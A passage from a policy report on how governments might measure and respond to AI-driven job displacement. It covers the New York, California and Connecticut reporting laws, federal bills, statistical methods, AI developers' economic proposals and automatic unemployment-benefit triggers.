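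Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether answering is mandatory. Gutstein and Uddin describe the box as mandatory, but employers may still have no reason to answer fully.

### New York's bill for annual reports

The AI Labor Information Act (S.8706-B in the Senate and A.9581-B in the Assembly) would require much more. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers any business that operates in New York and either employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded. It does not specify that these employees must work in New York. The CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* concludes that the act would cover most employers that operate in several states.

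By March 1 each year, these businesses would have to send the state's labor department three estimates for the previous calendar year:

- how many employees lost their jobs or some of their hours because of AI
- how many people they hired, or gave more hours, because of AI
- how many positions they used to fill but have decided not to fill because of AI

In each case, AI only has to be part of the reason. Employers would also describe what they use AI for, how often, and what human oversight and data protection they have. The department would have until June 29, 120 days after the deadline, to publish a combined report broken down by sector, region and business size.

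The third estimate improves on layoff notices, which miss positions that employers leave unfilled. However, the bill does not ask about age or occupation, so the state could not see the gap between young and older workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in exposed occupations. The department could add these questions without a new law, because the bill already allows it to.

A business that fails to report would face a penalty of up to $500 a day, or about $180,000 for a full year. It would first have 90 days to comply, and if it did, the labor commissioner would have to waive or reduce the penalty. The bill sets up no procedure for checking the estimates, so a company that filed on time and reported zero for every estimate would run little risk.

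The bill passed the Senate 38 to 22 and the Assembly 105 to 35 in June 2026, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors, Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson, campaigned for it with several unions. In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), they present the yearly data as a guide to spending on training and economic development. The bill also has some business support. The business group Upstate United favors collecting information before writing broader rules, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

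Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, asked how anyone would know what to report. He was not sure whether using ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone would count, and he thought the labor department should run a survey if it wanted to know. The Business Council of New York State objects in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* that separating AI from ordinary restructuring and market changes is "statistically speculative", and that the reports could expose trade secrets. The risk to trade secrets is fairly minor because the state would publish only combined figures, although a very large employer in a small sector might still be recognizable. The difficulty of isolating AI's effect is much more serious, and it applies to every scheme that asks employers to report the causes of job changes.

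Hochul had not acted on the bill by September 4, and no decision had been reported by early December. She has until the end of the year to decide, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). If she signs the bill as it stands, the first reports are due on March 1, 2027. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) suggests she might negotiate a later date because the department still has to design the forms.

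The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, considers a veto plausible because Hochul has vetoed other AI bills that businesses opposed. In November, she vetoed another, which had passed almost unanimously, after technology trade groups lobbied against it (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Her main objection was that it might violate free-speech protections, so that veto is weak evidence of how she will treat employment data. She could also approve the employment-data bill on the condition that legislators change it next year, as she did with at least five of the 61 bills in the November batch (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).

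### California and Connecticut

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect in July 2027. Giella reports that it requires employers to notify employees when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations. The state's Employment Development Department must then publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement and must also study AI's effect on hiring and the workplace. The study could be more valuable than the notices, which cover only people who already have jobs.

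SB 951 revises California's WARN law, which has applied to workplaces with at least 75 employees and to layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days. An employer that fails to give notice can owe back pay and a penalty of up to $500 a day. Employers therefore have a good reason to send a notice, but much less reason to cite AI in it as a cause of the layoffs.

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 became law in June 2026 and took effect in October. According to Giella, employers must address in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. Connecticut employers follow the federal WARN Act, which generally covers companies with 100 or more employees and requires 60 days' notice. By December, the rule had been in force for only about two months, so it is too early to compare its results with New York's.

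The three states word the question differently. New York asks whether technology contributed to a layoff, Connecticut whether there is a connection, and California whether AI was responsible. Suppose a company cuts staff in all three states, mainly because of weak sales but partly because of a new AI system. It could truthfully answer yes in New York and Connecticut but no in California. A total of the three states' figures would therefore have no clear meaning.

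### Bills in Congress

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief by Mittal and Manning, reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mainly aim to improve data on AI's effects and to support worker training. Some require tasks that Mittal and Manning doubt anyone can do reliably, such as attributing layoffs to AI or identifying workers who are likely to lose their jobs.

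The most demanding of the data bills is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would compile the data into a public report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining. Employers across the country would answer the same questions, but they would still have to judge for themselves which job changes AI caused.

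The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, relies more on official statistics. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would add questions to federal surveys about how workplaces use AI and which occupations it affects most. The Labor Department could hire AI experts and would have to track how workers move between affected jobs. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but sharing any other data about their use of AI would be voluntary.

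The PREPARE Act would also have the department develop benchmarks for which tasks AI may automate. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to an occupational task evaluation. Roll Call does not describe the benchmarks as a condition for releasing a model, so they would serve only as an indicator.

The Economy of the Future Commission Act, by Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds, would create a commission of legislators, academics and industry experts to recommend ways to help workers adapt, according to GovCIO's *Lawmakers Eye Coordinated Strategy for AI Workforce Development*. The other three of the six bills are mainly about training. Legislators in both parties are concerned about the subject, but the three who introduced the Workforce of the Future Act, one of the training bills, are all Democrats, FedScoop reports.

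Warner also sponsors the Workforce Transparency Act of 2026, which is not among the six. Under this bill, which OpenAI supports, AI developers and the businesses that use their products would share data voluntarily. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists it in the Senate's labor committee, with one cosponsor and no House version. A voluntary scheme could start quickly and might get more detail from willing companies than a compulsory form. But a company that had just replaced half its staff with AI could decline, so the data might make AI's effects look milder than they are.

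None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, though the PREPARE Act had a subcommittee hearing in July. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The Business Council's argument that federal law will soon make New York's reports redundant therefore looks premature.

### Surveys and monitoring units

Surveys can reach employers that never file a layoff notice. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of businesses whether they use AI, with new results every two weeks. Its researchers reported in early 2024 that firms often used AI for tasks that workers had been doing, but that few said it had reduced their headcount. Asking only whether a firm uses AI is a crude measure, because a firm in which one manager drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same answer as one that has automated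 its call center.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks employment by age and occupation through a monthly household survey, which it runs with the Census Bureau. It also surveys employers to count job openings, hires and departures. These figures can show that hiring has slowed, but not whether it slowed more at firms that adopted AI.

At the July hearing on the PREPARE Act, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, recommended linking businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, and adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file. American employers report each worker's pay every quarter for unemployment insurance, but usually not the worker's occupation. Suppose the phone company from earlier sections identified its 100 customer service representatives by occupation in these records and reported in a survey that it had adopted an AI agent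 in March. A statistical agency could then track the number of representatives there and at similar companies without an agent, without asking the phone company to explain any change.

Humlum and Vestergaard used this approach in Denmark, though companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. Palagashvili also asked for a timely count of new one-person businesses, because people who lose or leave jobs may start working for themselves. An agency that counted only employees might mistake them for people who had stopped working.

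Governments also need someone to combine these sources. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Labor Department, and the PREPARE Act would require one. Britain announced an AI and Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to monitor AI's effects on the labor market and advise ministers. The usefulness of these bodies' analysis depends on what data employers and AI developers are required to give them.

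Older laws outside the United States already require employers to report planned collective redundancies. In Britain, an employer planning 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must notify the government, and failing to do so is a crime. The notification form has long included new technology as a possible reason. A 1998 European Union directive requires employers to tell a public authority why they are planning collective redundancies, but it has no category for AI, so governments cannot easily total the redundancies attributed to AI across member states.

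China's Labor Contract Law requires employers to report a planned layoff to the labor authorities if it affects at least 20 people or 10% of the staff. It lists major technological innovation among the permitted grounds for such a layoff. Citing technology can therefore help an employer in China justify its decision, while an employer in New York gains nothing by citing it and may attract bad publicity. If both places counted the layoffs that employers blamed on technology, the difference between their counts might partly reflect the two laws rather than the effects of AI.

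### Why employers can't give a reliable number

Even an employer with no reason to mislead may have several correct answers to how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose a phone company has 100 representatives who each answer 50 calls a day. Its business declines, and its calls fall from 5,000 a day to 4,500. In the same year, it installs an AI agent that resolves 60% of those 4,500 calls. The other 1,800 require only 36 representatives, so the company dismisses 64.

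The number of those 64 job losses attributed to AI depends on the comparison. Without the agent, the company would have needed 90 people to handle 4,500 calls, 54 more than it has now. If the number of calls had stayed at 5,000, the agent would have reduced the staff from 100 to 40, a loss of 60 jobs. New York's bill counts employees displaced "in full or in part" because of AI, so the company might reasonably count all 64.

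A precise definition would help. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center urged senators at the July hearing to standardize definitions so that the figures are comparable. A regulator could ask, for example, how many more people the company would employ today without AI, which gives 54. But the company would still have to guess what would have happened without AI. If the agent allowed it to lower its prices, some of the remaining 4,500 calls may come from customers it would otherwise have lost, in which case the true answer would be less than 54.

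After a large reorganization, the human resources manager who fills in the form may know how many people left but not why. The manager's estimate would still look like data in the state's annual report, and adding up thousands of these estimates would not remove a shared bias.

Self-reports can still be useful for facts that employers know and an auditor could check against invoices and payrolls, such as when a company adopted a system, what the system does and which positions the company closed. In New York's bill, the questions about AI use may therefore produce better evidence than the estimates of jobs lost and gained.

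### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Suppose instead that the phone company still gets 5,000 calls a day and never dismisses anyone. If 30 representatives leave each year for their own reasons and the company does not replace them, it goes from 100 representatives to 40 in two years. It never has to file a WARN notice, and the people it would have hired for those 60 positions have no way of knowing that the jobs existed.

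The payroll and Copilot studies point to slower hiring so far rather than more layoffs. Layoff notices therefore cover the part of the labor market where AI has had the least visible effect.

AI's effect on jobs is hardest to see when a company grows without hiring. If the company's calls doubled to 10,000 and AI agents resolved the extra 5,000, it would keep all 100 representatives, but without AI it might have hired another 100. The table applies each design to these cases, assuming the company is large enough for every scheme to cover it.

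| Design | Company dismisses 60 people at once | Company doesn't replace 60 who leave | Company doubles its calls without hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices in New York, California and Connecticut | Visible, if the employer names AI | Not visible | Not visible |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Visible, if the employer names AI | Visible, if the employer names AI | Not visible |
| Survey of whether businesses use AI | Shows the use of AI but not the lost jobs | Shows the use of AI but not the lost jobs | Shows the use of AI but not the missing jobs |
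| Wage records with occupations, linked to AI use | Visible | Visible | Visible only by comparison with similar companies |

Linked records work best in all three cases, and employers would have to supply little beyond job titles and a few facts about their AI systems. The main drawbacks are delay and a loss of privacy, because the government would hold more detailed records on every worker. An agency needs several quarters of data to distinguish a trend from ordinary turnover, so linked records would be a poor way to detect a sudden shock. Layoff notices are faster, and their total can help detect a shock even if every employer leaves the AI box empty.

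### What developers could add

A developer can often see a change in how firms work before it appears in employment records. At the phone company that does not replace representatives who leave, the AI agent might resolve 3,000 calls a day from the first month, while the number of representatives takes two years to fall to 40. A report that AI agents were resolving many more customer service calls across the industry could therefore come well over a year before the full loss of jobs.

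The three state laws and New York's bill require employers to report, not the companies that supply the AI. Some developers voluntarily publish usage data, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, but they choose the categories and can change them. To make the figures comparable, a statistical agency could require every large developer to report the same measures each month, such as the volume of work by industry and type of task, and how much of it the AI finished without a person's help.

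These reports would not include a count of lost jobs, because developers do not see their customers' payrolls. The phone company might also divide its calls between two suppliers, or run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no developer would see the work. An increase in completed calls could mean fewer representatives, or that customers were calling more often because they no longer had to wait.

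An agency could avoid some of these problems by linking developers' business accounts to wage records under the confidentiality rules that protect other official statistics. It would then know how heavily the phone company used AI, not just that it used some, and could compare light and heavy users. Developers would probably object that their customer lists are trade secrets, and customers might object to the government seeing how they use AI. Publishing only industry totals would partly address that objection, as it does for wage data.

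Even this system would produce no data on a model until customers began using it. An agency that also tested new models could use the scores to decide which occupations to examine first. If a new model scored much higher than earlier ones on customer service tasks, for example, the agency could check usage and hiring at call centers every month instead of waiting for an annual report.

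## Who would act on a warning, and how?

A statistical agency that tested new models and tracked hiring could give an early warning, but it could not delay a model's release, pay unemployed workers or change taxes. Suppose a new model can resolve 4,500 of the phone company's 5,000 daily calls, up from 3,000 for the best earlier model, and does about as well for other companies. Its developer would know first, but governments have most of the tools for dealing with the consequences.

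### What developers could do

The developer could delay the model, sell it to only a few companies at first, or warn labor ministries. The main AI laws do not clearly require any of these steps for the sake of jobs, and no technical safeguard would protect the representatives once the model was on sale. A delay would cost the developer revenue, and its customers might buy a rival's model instead. Anthropic (2026) writes in its Economic Policy Framework that "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market".

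Anthropic therefore wants the same rules for every company. It would support regulations and incentives to slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10%, though it does not say what these would require. It also wants governments to make AI developers, including Anthropic, report how customers use their models and how this affects workers. Reporting would burden developers much less than a delay would.

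The rest of the framework recommends government policies for three levels of unemployment:

- At about 5%, every working-age American would eventually get an investment account that could hold shares in AI companies. Displaced workers who took lower-paid jobs would get wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference, and firms that retrained and kept their staff would get tax credits.
- At about 10%, unemployment benefits would last longer, and people who had used them up could get monthly payments for basic needs.
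- Above the historical peak, the government might need a basic income, a public investment fund and new taxes on AI. Anthropic lists these as options to study and does not yet recommend any of them.

Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for some of these measures is weak. For example, wage insurance helped displaced workers return to work in the United States, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

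Anthropic's position has become firmer since October 2025, when *Preparing for AI's economic impact* listed nine ideas from outside experts and said they were not necessarily the company's own. One was a tax on tokens, the units of text that models produce. Anthropic thought such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its profits. At the time, it was spending $10 million on economic research and events. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* announced another $350 million, with $200 million for trials and evaluations of public policies and $150 million for early-career fellowships.

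OpenAI began with services for workers, announcing certificates in AI skills and a jobs platform in *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (September 2025). Its proposals became much more ambitious in April 2026, when *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* included higher taxes on capital, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of the gains from AI. OpenAI did not say how to pay for the fund. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain valuation hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. A company worth $500 billion would give up $12.5 billion in shares in the first year.

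OpenAI names economic disruption, misuse and loss of control as serious risks in a passage Gardels quotes, but its safety framework covers only the last two. In its policy paper, OpenAI leaves most of the response to economic disruption to governments.

OpenAI calls its ideas exploratory, and at first it committed only small sums, with research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credit for using its models. Siddarth and Zaremba explain in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has since committed an initial $250 million to measurement, support for workers and new ways of sharing AI's gains. Anthropic's $350 million brings the total to $600 million. By the earlier estimate, two million displaced workers could lose at least $196 billion in earnings, so this money would cover about 0.3% of the loss even if all of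 it went to workers. The money is more useful for finding out which policies work.

Neither company has publicly promised to hold back a model because of its effect on jobs. Both stand to gain from proposals that leave them free to sell their models while governments deal with the results. Fortune (2026) reports that many readers of OpenAI's paper wondered how far to trust the company's motives.

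### Testers without budgets, ministries without tests

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, sometimes before release, mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. They could also test models on work tasks, but they have no mandate over employment and cannot pay benefits or train workers. The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published a list of 12 risks from generative AI in 2024. Frazier was shocked that job loss was not among them.

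Labor ministries have a duty to help people who lose their jobs, and many run training and benefit programs, but they rarely see a model's test results before the developer announces them. A few months' notice could be valuable because many American states pay unemployment benefits through outdated computer systems, which they could repair before the claims arrived. Anthropic notes that during the pandemic, these states took months to put emergency extensions into effect and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

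Finance ministries control the money, though they usually need a legislature's approval to spend it. They have a motive to act, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose $100 billion a year moves from wages taxed at 25% to profits taxed at 15%. The government loses $10 billion a year in revenue just as more people need support. To plan for this, a finance ministry would have to combine its own economic forecasts with information about what AI can do. It could not rely on developers' economic models instead. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's public scenario model leaves out policy responses and any fall in consumer spending.

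Central banks can act fastest, since they can cut interest rates without a legislative vote. The Federal Reserve must by law pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices. Lower rates encourage spending, which creates jobs, but a central bank cannot direct those jobs to former customer service representatives. Lower rates also make it cheaper for firms to invest in automation. A central bank could use work scores to improve its employment forecasts, but it would have little reason to change rates until it expected total employment or inflation to change.

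Somebody therefore has to connect the testers with the ministries. Anthropic proposes a small government unit that would track AI's effects by sector, check whether benefit systems could cope with a shock, and decide which early signals should trigger a response. Britain's AI and Future of Work Unit already does some of this. It could do more if the AI Security Institute regularly gave it the results of work tests, but ministers would still have to act on its advice.

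### Benefits that start automatically

Legislators can spend months arguing over a response while people run out of money. An automatic response avoids this delay because legislators agree in advance on the trigger and on what it releases.

The United States has had a program of this kind since 1970. Extended Benefits adds up to 13 or 20 weeks to regular unemployment benefits, depending partly on each state's economic conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. But its triggers can take effect late and unevenly, so Congress has also repeatedly passed emergency extensions. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let expanded benefits lapse when unemployment was nearly 10%, as Senator Bennet's office (2024) points out.

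On October 23, 2026, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and replace 75% of a worker's earnings, up to a maximum. A customer service representative who earned $800 a week would get $600 a week, or $15,600 over 26 weeks. The bill would extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, so the same person could get $31,200.

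CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes this as doubling benefits to 52 weeks. Wyden's bill builds on an earlier one that was more generous than that description suggests. Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) sets out a ladder in which the extra weeks come on top of the regular 26:

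| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

The first 13 weeks would also start if the national rate, averaged over three months, rose half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the past year. This second trigger responds much sooner. If unemployment started at 4% and rose by a quarter of a point each month, the half-point trigger would be met in the third month, when about 1.3 million more Americans would be out of work. The three-month average would not reach 8.5% until the nineteenth month, when about eight million more would be.

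These triggers depend on the unemployment rate, so nobody has to decide whether AI caused the layoffs. That question does arise with the Transition Wages program in another part of Wyden's bill, which would support people displaced by AI for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Someone would have to distinguish a worker who lost a job to an AI agent from one whose employer lost customers, even if both had the same trouble finding work.

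The bill also has an allowance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover. In the 2025 version, it paid $250 a week and covered people looking for their first job. The allowance could matter more than the longer benefits if AI continues to affect jobs mainly by reducing the hiring of young people.

To help pay for assistance, Wyden proposes taxing data center operators and ending several of their tax breaks, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The tax would raise money before any wave of layoffs, but operators would owe it whether or not their computers replaced any workers.

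Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would also tax large technology companies and put the money into an AI Horizon Fund for workers and communities, as supporters describe it in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The bill would pay for training, stronger unemployment benefits and many more national service jobs. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, thinks those jobs could give work experience to young people who cannot get entry-level positions because of AI. That fits the evidence so far better than aid for mass layoffs does, since these young people may never have had a job.

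Blake notes that Wyden's bill faces long odds in a committee that Republicans control. Even if it passed, support that ends after a year or 18 months might not be enough for someone whose whole occupation had shrunk. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well.

### Early triggers and reliable ones

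A government could set a trigger on outcomes, such as unemployment, or on capability, such as a score on a work test. Unemployment is a reliable measure of hardship, and governments publish it every month. Its main weakness is that it rises only after people have lost their jobs.

The unemployment rate also misses people who stop looking for work. The 6% unemployment in the economists' rapid scenario would trigger only 13 extra weeks on the 2025 ladder, no matter how many people had left the labor force, and Anthropic's framework would still be close to its lowest level. Anthropic therefore also recommends tracking labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share.

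OpenAI proposes a narrower trigger. According to Cabili (2026), in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*, income support, wage insurance and cash payments would start when measures of AI-related displacement crossed set thresholds and wind down as the labor market recovered. This would focus the money on harm from AI, but it requires a count of AI-related job losses, which employers have been unable to supply.

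A capability trigger could prompt action before anyone was laid off. But OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that a high score does not mean an occupation will disappear. AI had passed a 50% trigger on GDPval by December 2025, and eleven months later American unemployment was 4%.

A trigger tied to the Remote Labor Index could lead to the opposite mistake. The index leaves out customer service, so AI could replace most customer service representatives without affecting the score.

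How much a false alarm matters depends on the response it triggers. An unnecessary survey costs little, but needlessly delaying the release of a useful model could cost its customers billions. This suggests that evidence of AI capabilities is enough to trigger a cheap response, but that an expensive one should require evidence of economic outcomes.

### A hypothetical scheme for customer service

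A hypothetical country has 20 million workers, including 400,000 customer service representatives who each earn $800 a week. Representatives who lose their jobs can get $600 a week for 26 weeks. The country sets up a scheme with three signals. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Signal | Who receives it | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best model's success rate on whole customer service projects rises from 20% to 50% within a year | Statistical agency, from the AI safety institute | Survey 2,000 employers every month for a year about AI use and hiring | $5 million |
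| Hiring of representatives falls 20% further than hiring in similar, less exposed occupations for two quarters | Labor and finance ministries, from the statistical agency | Update the payment system, reserve training places and budget for longer benefits | $50 million |
| Average unemployment over three months rises half a point above its low for the past year | Benefit agency, from the statistical agency | Pay up to 26 more weeks of benefits to anyone still out of work | Small, because the money goes only to people who are unemployed |

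The safety institute keeps its projects private so that developers cannot train for them. The projects include follow-up questions and angry customers. The central bank receives all three signals and decides for itself whether to change interest rates.

In the first scenario, the score rises but customers refuse to deal with AI agents. Hiring stays steady, and the country has spent $5 million on surveys it did not need. If hiring then falls for an unrelated reason, the ministries spend another $50 million on preparations, although a better payment system would be useful in any recession. The total is $55 million, or $2.75 per worker. If the high score had instead triggered a $10,000 training subsidy for every representative, the country would have spent $4 billion preparing people to leave jobs that were not disappearing.

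Suppose the test covers only written messages and a new model is excellent on the phone, so the first signal never comes. Employers dismiss 100,000 representatives within a few months, too quickly for two quarters of hiring data to give a warning. Those layoffs add half a point to the unemployment rate, so the third signal still releases the money. But the ministries have prepared nothing, so 60,000 people use up their regular benefits and then wait 13 weeks for the next payment. Each goes without $7,800, for a total of $468 million.

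On these figures, eight complete false alarms at $55 million each would cost the country $440 million, less than the $468 million in payments that one missed warning would delay. The comparison is rough, because the government still has the $468 million and may pay it later. The real harm is to families, who may, for example, miss rent or loan payments while they wait.

The third signal does not depend on the first two, so a bad test can delay the preparations without blocking the payments. But the third signal can still miss a smaller shock. If employers dismissed only 60,000 representatives, unemployment would rise by 0.3 percentage points and nobody would get the extra 26 weeks. The country could add a trigger for single occupations, such as a doubling in the number of former representatives who claim benefits, and extend payments for that group alone.
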